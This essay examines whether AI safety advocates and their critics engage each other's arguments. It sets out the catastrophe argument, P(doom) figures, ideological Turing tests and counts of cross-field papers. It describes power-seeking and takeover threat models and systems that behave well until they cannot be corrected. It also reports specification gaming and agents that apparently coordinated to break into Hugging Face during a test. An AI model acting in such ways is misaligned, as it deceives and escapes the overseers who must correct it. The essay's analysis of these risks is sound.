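# Do AI Safety Advocates and Their Critics Answer Each Other's Arguments?

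## The complaint of not being answered, made by both sides

Advocates of artificial intelligence (AI) safety and their critics each complain that the other side does not answer their arguments. Advocates argue that advanced AI carries a serious risk of catastrophe and that reducing this risk should be a priority. Critics, for various reasons, reject that argument or think the risk should not be a priority. Warnings that AI could destroy humanity, and objections to them, have circulated for well over a decade. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the case at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014). In May 2023 hundreds of experts signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority.

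Advocates come from several places. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Others work for AI companies. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* reports that the alarm of September 2026 began with Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, another researcher there, backed him and put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade above 10 percent.

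### The argument for catastrophe

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, divided the case into six premises. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, reduced it to four stages. The core of both fits into five steps:

1. **Capability.** Developers will build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy, engineering and persuasion. These systems will make plans, and will represent accurately what power over people would do for those plans.
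2. **Deployment.** Companies and governments will have strong incentives to build such systems and put them to use.
3. **Misalignment.** Some of the systems will pursue goals that differ from the ones their designers intended, yet will look good enough for someone to deploy them.
4. **Power-seeking.** Systems with such goals will try to gain and keep power, because power helps with almost any goal.
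5. **Catastrophe.** Some of these attempts will succeed, and humanity will permanently lose control of its future. That is an existential catastrophe, a term that covers human extinction and any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

Step 3 has two main mechanisms. In specification gaming, a system meets its objective as written but not as intended. Hadshar's example is an agent that OpenAI trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent earned points for hitting targets along the course, so it went in circles, crashing and catching fire, instead of heading for the finish line. In goal misgeneralization, a system learns a goal that matches the intended one throughout training but differs from it afterwards.

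Step 4 depends on instrumental convergence, the claim that resources, influence and continued operation will usually help an agent achieve its ultimate goals, whatever they are. The argument therefore doesn't require the machine to be malicious. Carlsmith contrasts a power-seeking system, which would work against the people trying to stop it, with a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to contain but does not try to spread.

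Hadshar judged the evidence "concerning but inconclusive", with strong evidence of specification gaming, sparse evidence of goal misgeneralization, and, as of 2023, no public examples of misaligned power-seeking. Since then, Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* recounts, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found ways to coordinate and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models, in July 2026. That falls far short of step 5, and a break-in during a test does not settle whether step 4 holds in general.

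Many participants compress their view of all this into a number. *P(doom)* is a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith shows where his comes from. He assigns each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, and the overall figure is the product:

P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1–2) × … × P(6 | 1–5)

He estimated about 5 percent by 2070 and raised the figure to more than 10 percent in May 2022. Small disagreements about the premises compound when their probabilities are multiplied. Six premises at 60 percent each give just under 5 percent, and raising each to 70 percent gives almost 12 percent.

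Estimates of the probability of AI doom run from 99 percent, given by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to effectively zero, given by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun. Field (2025) tried to explain these extremes with a survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who coauthored the scenario *AI 2027*, has put the odds between one in five and one in three, according to his opponent Pinker (2026) in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. These estimates do not all refer to the same event. In *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, the commentator Prakash Narayanan told the podcaster Liron Shapira that his own estimate for 2050 was zero, but he also allowed a 5 percent chance that a silicon substrate will replace every human body by then, which many advocates would call doom.

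*Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026) quotes Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, calling such estimates "moods with decimal points." The jibe fits a bare number better than it fits Carlsmith's estimate, where a critic can at least see which premise to dispute.

### Three bodies of criticism

The normal technology view comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan (a different Narayanan) and Sayash Kapoor, who set it out in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to spread, and governments to learn to manage it, over decades, as happened with electricity and the internet. They object to treating it as a separate species that may become superintelligent. They count electricity as normal too, so "normal" does not mean minor. In autumn 2026, in *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, they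 agreed with advocates that societies invest far too little in guarding against rare disasters. They pointed to at least eleven high-level panels on pandemics since 2009 and said governments had mostly not carried out their recommendations. But they think AI amplifies existing risks, and they doubt that aligning the models is the way to deal with a danger such as engineered disease.

AI ethics research deals with bias, fairness, accountability and the harms that AI systems already cause. Its main venues are the FAccT and AIES conferences, both dating from 2018. Its best-known objection to AI safety advocates is the distraction argument, which *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes as the claim that a focus on improbable extinction draws money, talent and attention away from harms that fall on marginalized communities now. The paper contrasts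 AI safety research, which treats alignment as a problem of control, with AI ethics, which treats it as a problem of justice. A 2019 healthcare screening system illustrates the difference. It used patients' expected costs as a stand-in for need. Hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients, who had worse access to care, so the system rated them as less sick than they were. Hadshar classes the case as specification gaming and uses it as evidence about future systems, while an ethics researcher would study the wrong done to those patients for its own sake.

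Skeptical forecasters start from track records. *Red-teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes their case by arguing that any estimate of extinction risk should start from a base rate of zero, because humanity has never gone extinct, and that forecasts more than about five years out are too unreliable to guide policy. The post concedes that the past is a limited guide, and an advocate would press that point, since no earlier century had the technology in question. This kind of skepticism gets its weight from superforecasters, generalists with top records in forecasting tournaments.

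Some critics fit none of these groups. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) grants the structure of the advocates' argument but disputes step 4. He argues that no leading defense of instrumental convergence establishes a version strong enough to support the conclusion.

These critics also contradict one another, so a reply to one may not answer the others. Eryk Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, considers today's systems brittle and nowhere near outsmarting humans. Prakash Narayanan thinks AI may already be smarter than any individual human and expects it to begin improving itself within a year, but he still rejects doom because, in a market with many players, someone has to pay for every data center. Impressive test results would therefore weaken Salvaggio's argument but not Narayanan's. Similarly, a perfect reply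 to Thorstad on instrumental convergence would not settle Kapoor's question of how fast hospitals and factories adopt AI, or the ethics researchers' question of whether people harmed by today's systems get their share of attention.

### The complaint in both directions

Advocates say that critics dismiss the argument without having learned it, and they often say this of Pinker. In an AI Alignment Forum discussion of *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, an admirer of Pinker's books regretted that he had spent years in the debate "without showing a familiarity with many of the core AI concepts." In 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate with money at stake. Pinker declined that September in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, arguing that competitive debates are a poor way to seek the truth. Alexander's reply, *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, went through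 Pinker's arguments one at a time and also called his public writing on AI dishonorable.

Critics make much the same complaint. Salvaggio, a fellow at the publication Tech Policy Press, reports that at conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental work, a participant who insists that AGI is implausible may find the point "dismissed as unhelpful." Pinker complained in 2023 that discussions of the threat had lost touch with evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology and the history of technology, in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023). Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who run an AI company, have a different complaint. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), they say they want to engage with the people who accuse them of endangering the world but find no standard argument to respond to.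 They chose to respond to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which is reasonable, though a rebuttal of the book does not answer Carlsmith's arguments.

The quarrel between safety and ethics researchers hardened after March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes what followed as the start of a conflict over identity. That October, Schneier and Sanders (2023), in *AI Risks*, faulted every faction for promoting its own viewpoint, usually without acknowledging the alternatives, although they openly side with the ethics camp. This need not be a sign of bad faith. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, think it is hard to understand one worldview while committed to another.

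Nearly all of this is testimony. Salvaggio gives no names and no counts, and the forum comment concerns one man.

### A scale of engagement

"They ignore us" can mean anything from silence to a reply that missed the point, so we need to distinguish degrees of being ignored. Suppose a critic named Vega writes that hospitals will take decades to hand decisions to AI because of liability law, so society will have time to catch errors. An advocate then publishes an essay on AI in medicine.

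| Step | What the writer does | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No mention | "AI will run most hospitals by 2032." |
| 1 | Mention | "Some people, Vega among them, expect a slower pace." |
| 2 | Comment on the author's motives | "Vega advises a doctors' union, so her doubts are no surprise." |
| 3 | Reply to a version the author would reject | "Vega thinks AI is useless in medicine, yet it already reads X-rays." |
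| 4 | Reply to a version the author would accept | "Vega expects liability law to slow hospitals. It will not slow patients who consult an AI at home." |
| 5 | Statement of what the reply changed | "Because of Vega's point I now say 2045 for hospitals. My worry about home use stands." |

The scale works the same way when a critic writes about an advocate. A text is graded by the highest step it reaches, so an essay that sneers at Vega's union and then answers her argument still counts as step 4. A writer can reach step 5 without conceding, by saying that the argument changed nothing and explaining why. Only the original author can settle whether a reply belongs at step 3 or step 4. Steelmanning, or constructing the strongest version of an opponent's argument, aims at step 4, as does the ideological Turing test, which asks whether opponents would mistake a writer's statement of their view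 for one written by their own side. The scale measures how writers treat opposing arguments, not whether their own views about AI are correct.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) has an earlier measure, which scores AI safety and AI ethics papers from 1 to 4 on how directly they address the other field. Papers that make the other field's positions their central topic score 4, whether they are constructive or hostile, and a separate integration score distinguishes the two. A paper could therefore score 4 on that measure and be at step 2 or 3 here.

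Step 2 is common in practice. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) lists the motives that commentators attribute to AI companies that warn of extinction: hyping their products, distracting from present harms, and bringing in rules that would shut out smaller rivals. He replies that experts without company ties are just as worried, and that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. This is a good answer to a claim about motives, but it does not address Narayanan and Kapoor, who think the warnings are sincere but wrong.

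### What would show that someone ignored an argument

Three different claims travel under the same complaint, and each needs its own evidence.

The narrowest version of the complaint is that a particular advocate ignored a particular critic. A reader can check this, but only by reading everything the advocate wrote after the criticism appeared, including footnotes. Carlsmith, for example, writes in his report that he aims to respond to objections raised since the early work on the topic, and he names the critics, including Pinker and LeCun, only in a footnote. The footnote establishes step 1, but to find out whether he reached step 4, a reader has to match his passages to their objections. Hadshar's study is harder to judge. She interviewed six researchers, none of them skeptical of existential risk, and disclosed this, explaining that she lacked the resources for a representative sample.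 Yet one of the six volunteered one of the critics' main points, that the evidence is weaker than the kind policymakers normally rely on, and called it the best objection he hears from "really smart people." Even an advocate who did ignore a critic may have done nothing wrong, since nobody can answer everyone.

A broader claim is that leading advocates usually ignore their critics. Measuring how often they do so requires a list of leading advocates and a list of criticisms that deserved an answer, both fixed before anyone looks at the replies. It also requires a comparison, such as how often leading critics answer advocates.

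The broadest claim is that the community as a whole has no answer. One adequate reply to an argument, from anyone, refutes the claim for that argument, even if every famous advocate ignored it, so the search has to cover preprints, blogs and forums as well as journals. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk*, published in *Ethics and Information Technology* in March 2026, reconstructs three popular objections and begins by observing that academic literature had given such skepticism little rigorous treatment. That observation is evidence about journals, not about replies published elsewhere. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) discusses Thorstad's earlier work in detail and concedes that nobody yet has a satisfactory general formalization of the claim he attacks, so the community has not been silent on his objection to step 4. Whether the reply succeeds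 is a separate question. People who say "they have no answer" often mean that no answer succeeds, which is a judgment about AI rather than about whether anyone replied.

Vivid examples cannot show that either side generally fails to answer the other. If fifty prominent advocates each published twenty pieces and treated their critics fairly in 90 percent of them, there would still be a hundred unfair pieces, and those are the ones angry readers would pass around. If the same advocates were fair in only 10 percent, the ten worst pieces would look much the same, so a reader who had seen only those ten could not tell whether the advocates were usually fair or usually unfair.

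## Steelmanning and the ideological Turing test: what passing would take

The upper steps of the scale of engagement depend on describing an opponent's view accurately. Philosophers, psychologists and bloggers have proposed several ways to check this, and they disagree mainly about whether a critic should restate what the opponent said or improve on it.

### Restating a view and distorting it

The principle of charity began as a rule for interpreting words. The philosopher Neil Wilson, who named it in 1959, held that a listener who is unsure what a speaker is referring to should choose the reading that makes as many of the speaker's statements true as possible. Textbooks later broadened this into advice to read an argument in its most sensible form, without saying how far a reader may improve it. The philosopher Trudy Govier preferred a plainer rule, "interpret as well as you can", under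 which a reader attends to irony, qualifying phrases and context but doesn't make the argument better or worse than it was. *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success* (Younis 2026) traces her rule to a 1981 paper.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett published a stricter procedure in 2013. A critic should first restate the target's position so fairly that the target replies, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way." The critic should then list points of agreement, especially unusual ones, followed by anything learned from the target, before raising any objection. Dennett credited these rules to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, though he reconstructed them from his memory of their correspondence. In his own 1960 version, Rapoport also asked each debater to state the conditions under which the other would be right. Younis points out that Dennett's first rule requires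 only a clear and fair statement of the opponent's position, though readers often take it as a call to strengthen the opponent's case.

In *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014), Scott Aikin and John Casey, who study argument, distinguish the straw man, which distorts what the opponent said, from the weak man, which accurately quotes the worst of the opponent's several arguments, and the hollow man, which is an invented position pinned on unnamed people ("some say"). They don't count all of these as fallacies. A writer may answer the silliest argument first, but it is a fallacy to use that argument to end the discussion or to suggest that the opponent isn't worth hearing. In the AI dispute, the weak man deserves the most suspicion because people on both sides have made bad arguments, and a reader who checks the quotation will find it accurate.

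Misrepresenting an opponent hurts a speaker's credibility when the audience can see the distortion. Younis had participants read short exchanges about charitable giving, and they found speakers who misrepresented their opponents less trustworthy and less reasonable. An earlier study by Bizer and colleagues, which Younis reviews, found that a straw man could help a political candidate among readers with little stake in the election. People who see an attack on Pinker or Yudkowsky in a social media feed often have little at stake and no copy of the original, so a distortion may hurt the attacker's credibility less there.

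### The quarrel over steelmanning

Some AI safety advocates object to steelmanning as a habit. Rob Bensinger, who has worked on communications at MIRI, argues in *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche* that it is a useful skill for occasional use but a bad habit in ordinary argument (ITT stands for ideological Turing test).

His main objection is that the improved argument may no longer be the opponent's. He quotes Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy, who finds that steelmanned versions of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views", and Yudkowsky, who thinks steelmen are usually weaker than the originals. A critic repairs an argument using his own assumptions, which are often what the two sides disagree about. Suppose an advocate improves the normal technology view into "AI will spread slowly, so we have time to solve alignment." This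 makes Narayanan and Kapoor sound more reasonable to advocates by removing their doubt that alignment is the right defense. A fairness researcher could do the same to an advocate by rewriting "AI systems may seize power" as "AI companies have too much power."

Bensinger objects to the word "charity" because it covers two different aims, being friendly and having accurate beliefs about other people. What someone believes is a factual question, and a reader who leans toward the more flattering answer will get a biased one. The word also lets people avoid answering criticism. If a critic shows that a claim has absurd consequences, its author can just call the critic uncharitable.

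Aikin and Casey add a harm to third parties, which they call the iron man. In a television interview, the Republican politician Eric Cantor denied that Ronald Reagan had ever raised taxes. A blogger defended him by arguing that taxes had fallen overall under Reagan, a different and better claim, and accused the interviewer of dishonesty, though she had been right about what Cantor said. Similarly, someone might announce that AI will certainly kill everyone by 2030, and when a critic objects, a sympathizer might scold the critic for ignoring the "real" argument that the risk is worth taking seriously.

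Zack Davis defends steelmanning in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* (2024). He usually wants to know how the world works, and other people's theories interest him only as a means to that end. If someone offers a flawed criticism of his ideas, he wants to fix it and see whether the fixed version undermines them. He could not pass as a believer in extrasensory perception, but he doesn't think he has to study the subject before rejecting it. He also doesn't want his critics to have to imitate him before they criticize him, since that would only delay his finding out that he is wrong. He concedes that some people who think they are improving an argument make it worse, and that they should try the ideological Turing test first.

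Commenters on both posts suggested a division of labor. One, replying to Bensinger, wanted a philosophy paper to attack the best nearby version of an argument, because its readers care whether the conclusion is true. Another, replying to Davis, thought steelmanning suited positions and the ideological Turing test suited people. By that division, rebutting the complaint that a particular advocate never answered a particular critic requires a reply to the critic's own argument, but a steelman can refute the claim that nobody has an answer. A steelman should still be labeled with whose it is. A commenter on *In favor of steelmanning*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, liked the phrase "fanfiction of your idea", which doesn't imply that the person repairing the argument knows better.

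### Caplan's test and what experiments have found

The ideological Turing test grew out of a 2011 interview in which the economist Paul Krugman claimed that liberals can explain what conservatives think, but conservatives cannot do the same for liberals. Bryan Caplan, a libertarian economist, proposed a way to test this in *The Ideological Turing Test*, a post on his blog Bet On It. Alan Turing had suggested judging a machine by whether it could pass for a human in conversation, and Caplan adapted the idea to judge people by whether they could "state opposing views as clearly and persuasively as their proponents." He would join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was the impostor. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians. Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more people than Krugman.

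He added that the comparison must match intellectuals with intellectuals, preferably in the same field. When he asked readers for sample entries, one pointed out that the writers of the first attempts had signed them, so everyone knew who was pretending.

Econlib (2013) recounts a similar but much earlier test, a 1972 study in which the psychologists Dawes, Singer and Lemons asked students for and against the Vietnam War to write statements that a typical "hawk" and a typical "dove" would endorse. Hawks rejected 16 of the 40 hawk statements written by doves as too extreme, but they also rejected 11 of the 40 written by other hawks. Doves rejected 9 of the 40 dove statements written by hawks and 8 of the 40 written by other doves. The typical mistake was exaggeration. Without the comparison to statements by real hawks, the doves would have seemed much worse at imitating hawks than they were.

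In *The straw man effect* (2022), Yeomans paid partisans to describe the most common arguments for and against ObamaCare, and found that they imitated the other side poorly. In *The Ideological Turing Test* (2025), Brand, Brady and Stafford found that people in Britain did better. They asked 600 people to give three reasons for their own position and three for the opposite one, on veganism, Brexit or Covid-19 vaccines. Another 1,200 people rated how far they agreed with the reasons, without knowing who had written them. A reason passed if real holders of the view agreed with it at least as much as they agreed, on average, with reasons from their own side. About 71 percent of the reasons passed on veganism, about 65 percent on Brexit and 54 percent on vaccines, and neither side of any topic did reliably better than the other.

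Brand and colleagues also tried a simpler criterion, whether raters agreed with the argument. By that measure, non-vegans passed 71 percent of the time and vegans only 32 percent. The gap came from the judges, since vegans agreed with almost any argument for veganism, while non-vegans were lukewarm even about arguments from other non-vegans. Time spent reading about a topic, or arguing about it with opponents, did not make people more likely to pass, which is a reason to doubt that years in the AI debate produce understanding.

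The researchers' editing probably made the imitations more convincing. They rewrote every reason in the first person and cut the insults, so the raters never saw that one writer, asked to speak for people who refuse vaccines, had called them "idiots".

Adam Mastroianni and two colleagues ran something closer to a real impostor game, described in *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* on the blog Experimental History. In 2019 they had 902 Americans write at least 100 words explaining why they were Democrats or Republicans, with half of them lying, and offered a bonus for fooling readers. A second group of 746 people each judged 16 statements and did no better than chance, even on statements claiming to come from their own party. The strength of a writer's partisanship made no difference. A statistical model still sorted true statements from false ones correctly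 about 70 percent of the time, so the fakes contained clues that people missed.

A hundred words is probably easy to fake when almost every American knows the slogans of both parties. Mastroianni acknowledges that longer essays or direct questions might expose the fakers. Positions in the AI dispute should be harder to fake, since fewer people have heard a fairness researcher or a forecaster explain their reasoning at length.

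### A test for the AI dispute

A usable version would go like this:

1. **Choose one question and one group of critics.** The question could be whether governments should make preventing a loss of control over AI a top priority. The normal technology view, AI ethics research and skeptical forecasting each need their own test.
2. **Recruit the writers.** Genuine essays come from people who hold the view and work on the subject. Imitations come from advocates of comparable standing. Each person writes one new essay of about 800 words under supervision, because a chatbot can now produce a passable imitation on request.
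3. **Recruit the judges.** They hold the view too, but wrote none of the essays and do not know who did.
4. **Mix the essays.** Each judge reads a random selection in random order, knowing only that an essay is as likely to be an imitation as not. Judges earn money for correct guesses. Nobody edits out the insults.
5. **Allow questions.** Each writer answers two written questions from the judges, which restores part of Caplan's chat room.
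6. **Ask for reasons.** Judges mark any sentence that a real holder would not write, and say whether the fault is in the substance or the vocabulary. Bensinger cares only about substance, and an advocate shouldn't fail because she used her own side's jargon.
7. **Fix the passing mark in advance.** The organizers set the largest gap they will accept between genuine essays and imitations, say 10 percentage points. Imitators pass if the whole margin of error lies below that gap.
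8. **Run it the other way.** Critics pose as advocates, and advocates judge.

Step 7 needs some arithmetic, so consider an invented example. Fifty critics each judge ten genuine essays and ten by advocates posing as critics, which gives 500 judgments of each kind. The critics rate the genuine essays as genuine 70 percent of the time and the imitations 60 percent of the time. If all the judgments are independent, the standard error of the gap is

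√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 500) = 0.03

or 3 percentage points. The gap of 10 points is more than three standard errors, and its 95 percent margin of error runs from about 4 to 16. The imitators are detectably worse than the real critics, and they fail. A reader who saw only that 60 percent of judgments accepted the imitations might have thought they did well.

But the judgments aren't independent, because all fifty critics read the same ten imitations. If one advocate writes that holders of the normal technology view consider AI useless, most of the fifty will notice, and that one mistake will count against the imitators up to fifty times. If another advocate used to run a hospital and writes a convincing essay about slow adoption, most of the fifty will be fooled. The test sampled only ten imitators, and ten others might have done better or worse.

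How much this matters depends on how widely essays vary. Suppose the share of judges an essay convinces has a standard deviation of 15 points, so that about two thirds of genuine essays convince between 55 and 85 percent of judges. The standard error is then about 7 points, and the margin of error runs from roughly −4 to 24. By the rule in step 7, the imitators have neither passed nor been shown to be worse, which means the test was too small.

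| Essays of each kind | Judges | Essays of each kind per judge | Total judgments | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 10 | 1,000 | 7.3 points |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 2,000 | 7.0 points |
| 20 | 50 | 20 | 2,000 | 5.2 points |
| 100 | 50 | 10 | 1,000 | 3.5 points |

Doubling the number of judges barely reduces the error, because it only measures the same ten imitations more precisely. Spreading the original 1,000 judgments over ten times as many essays halves the error. Variation among judges adds less error, because a gullible judge accepts more genuine essays as well as more imitations, and this mostly cancels out when the two acceptance rates are compared. Brand and colleagues dealt with these problems by including separate effects for each rater, writer and argument in their statistical model.

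### What each side would have to say

The six statements below are invented, and each is an attempt to state a view as its holders would. In each pair, an advocate poses as a critic, and then that critic poses as an advocate.

As a holder of the normal technology view, an advocate might write:

> AI may change the world as much as electricity did, but the change will take decades, because hospitals, courts and factories have to reorganize around it, and people decide how much control to hand over. Scoring high on a test does not give an AI power. I expect serious accidents and abuse, so I want defenses that hold whichever model fails. Making one model's goals safe will not stop someone from using it, or another model, to do harm.

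The usual error is to write that AI is hype and that progress is about to stall. Other critics believe that, but someone who holds this view can accept rapid progress in the laboratory and still expect slow change outside it. Posing as an advocate, the same critic might write:

> The danger does not depend on a sudden leap. Companies that let AI decide will beat companies that wait for human approval, so people will give up control a little at a time, and each step will look sensible. Nobody can yet check what goal a capable system has learned. A system with the wrong goal has reason to behave well until we can no longer correct it, so the kind of small accidents that taught us to manage electricity may not warn us in time.

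Critics who try to state the advocates' case tend to go wrong by making it depend entirely on a machine that suddenly becomes godlike. Some advocates do expect a fast takeoff, but the worry about handing over control remains even if AI spreads slowly.

The fairness researcher is probably the hardest for an advocate to imitate, because the two fields ask different questions about a case like the healthcare system that measured need by cost:

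> Somebody chose that measure, and the Black patients who lost out had no say in the choice and no way to appeal it. I would object even if nobody ever built a more powerful system. When companies and their funders decide that a hypothetical catastrophe is the main problem, they also decide that people who are already being harmed can wait.

An advocate will be tempted to describe the harm as a technical bug that better data would fix, or as a small disaster to rank below a large one. Either version leaves out the question of who gets to decide. Posing as an advocate, the fairness researcher might write:

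> Those patients matter to me, and a catastrophe would take them too. The case frightens me because the system did what its makers measured and still looked good enough to use. If a far more capable system has a flawed goal of the same kind and a reason to resist correction, no regulator can put it right afterwards. I care about this even without counting future generations, because it could happen to people alive today. I would be glad to see the companies stop.

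Critics commonly make the mistake of portraying advocates as speaking for the industry, or as weighing trillions of future people against today's poor. Some advocates do give great weight to future generations, so this portrayal is more often a weak man (a weak argument that some advocates do make) than a straw man.

As a skeptical superforecaster, an advocate might write:

> People have predicted the end of humanity many times, and it has never come, so I start from a low estimate. Killing everyone is much harder than killing many people, and extinction by AI would require several things to go wrong in a row while billions of people fail to respond. I put the chance well below 1 percent this century. I would raise that if AI systems took resources outside a test and kept them against determined opposition.

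Writing "zero" or "science fiction" would give the imitator away. Forecasters lose points for misplaced certainty, so a skeptical one gives a small number and says what would change it. The forecaster posing as an advocate has the opposite problem:

> The past cannot settle this, because no earlier generation built anything better than itself at science, planning and persuasion. Many different failures end with systems we cannot correct permanently holding power, so my argument does not depend on any one of them happening. When I give each step a probability and multiply them, I still get more than 10 percent.

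Someone with little practice at imitating safety advocates will predict certain doom by a particular route, such as a machine that turns everyone into paper clips. But advocates' estimates of the risk vary widely, and an essay that treated the most extreme advocate as typical would repeat the mistake the doves of 1972 made about hawks.

### An attempt on Doom Debates

Liron Shapira tried this on his podcast Doom Debates, where he prepared for a debate with the economist Robin Hanson by arguing Hanson's side himself. In *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*, Shapira puts his own P(doom) at around 50 percent and Hanson's at less than 1 percent. Although Shapira had read nearly everything Hanson had written on AI doom, he reported afterwards, in *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, that the exercise "wasn't quite enough to fully anticipate the real Robin's answers."

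Those answers show how specific an imitation would have to be. Hanson tracks the share of jobs that AI can do more cheaply than people, and thinks human-level AI could be a century away. He ranks culture alongside brains among the great forces in history, because humans had large brains for half a million years before growth took off. He also argues that small parts of the world find it hard to grow much faster than the whole, which counts against one AI system racing ahead of everyone else. Someone who knew only that Hanson doubts AI doom could not have guessed these reasons. Shapira says that most of his guests hold a few loosely connected beliefs that he can quickly reconstruct, but that Hanson holds many claims that support one another.

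Shapira reports no blind judges and no score, so this was a rehearsal rather than a test. His verdict is still fairly credible, because it counts against him. He could have made it a proper test by having Hanson answer the same questions in writing and asking Hanson's regular readers to tell the two sets of answers apart. Even after rehearsing, he still had to listen to Hanson. He spent much of the debate asking questions, which annoyed listeners who wanted a fight, and wrote his best counterarguments after five more hours with the recording.

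### What a pass leaves open

Someone can pass the test by reproducing a view convincingly without having weighed it fairly. Mastroianni illustrates the test with Ron Stallworth, a Black police officer in Colorado Springs who convinced the Ku Klux Klan by telephone in 1978 that he was a white supremacist. He understood the Klan well enough to fool its leader, but that didn't require giving its ideas a fair hearing. Similarly, an AI safety advocate could pass as a fairness researcher and then publish a straw man of that field's arguments because it gets more readers. Volunteers for such a test would also tend to be the people most confident of passing, so their success would be weak evidence about leading advocates in general.

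A pass also does not show that the imitated view is wrong. Caplan thinks it is some evidence, because a position is less likely to be true if someone can explain it correctly and still rejects it. That might help if people who understood both views tended to settle on the same one. But Mastroianni found that Democrats and Republicans could each imitate the other, so the inference would count against both parties. The same problem arises with AI, where concerned experts and skeptical forecasters who debated under agreed rules could summarize each other's arguments and still disagreed.

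Failing the test proves just as little about AI itself. Davis cannot speak for believers in extrasensory perception, but his ignorance is no evidence that they are right. If an advocate cannot pass as a forecaster, her replies to forecasters may not address their actual arguments, but her estimate of the danger could still be better than theirs. Passing also doesn't show whether she would accept her own standard of evidence if it counted against her, which is what the symmetry test checks.

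## What paper counts and expert surveys show

An ideological Turing test can show whether particular people understand a view they reject, but not how often a whole field takes up its opponents' arguments. Several teams have tried to count that since 2025, most of them by comparing AI safety research with AI ethics research. These fields are easy to compare because both have conferences and publication lists, but the comparison only approximates the dispute between advocates and critics. A safety researcher may work on reliability without holding any view about extinction, and critics such as Pinker, Thorstad and the skeptical superforecasters belong to neither field.

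### Sorting 3,555 papers

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 papers, about half from each field, and posted their first results in March 2026. In the current version, a language model read each paper's title and abstract, and the full text of all but 19, then gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4.

A paper gets an engagement score of 4 if its central topic is the other field's positions or the tension between the fields, 3 if these are a major thread, 2 if it cites the other field in passing, and 1 if it never addresses the other field. Shared subject matter doesn't count as engagement.

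The integration score measures how far a paper connects the two fields' concerns. A paper scores 1 if it stays inside one field or treats the other only as an opponent to discredit, and 2 if it covers topics from both without really connecting them. It scores 3 if it argues that the concerns are connected, and 4 if it builds something that serves both fields, such as a joint method or policy proposal.

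Scores of 1 and 2 count as low and scores of 3 and 4 as high, which gives four combinations. Four hypothetical papers can illustrate them, all about the healthcare system that used patients' costs to estimate their needs. The first proposes a better measure of need and never mentions AI safety, so it counts as disengagement. The second argues that the case is both an injustice and a badly specified objective, and draws on both fields, but doesn't discuss what safety researchers think should come first. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call this compartmentalized coexistence. The third argues that safety researchers' fears about future systems distract from these patients, so it counts as radical confrontation. The fourth weighs the safety researchers' claim that flawed objectives become more dangerous as systems improve, then designs an audit for both injustice and flawed objectives, so it counts as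 critical bridging.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 95.97% | 94.81% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 1.36% (24) | 2.71% (48) |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.48% (26) | 0.34% (6) |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.19% (21) | 2.14% (38) |
| Both high-engagement modes together | High | Either | 2.67% (47) | 2.48% (44) |

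Across both fields, 95.4 percent of papers were classified as disengaged from the other field. The main comparison concerns the remaining papers. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field, for instance by arguing that worries about losing control assume abilities that deployed systems often lack. Safety papers were more likely to combine the two fields' concerns.

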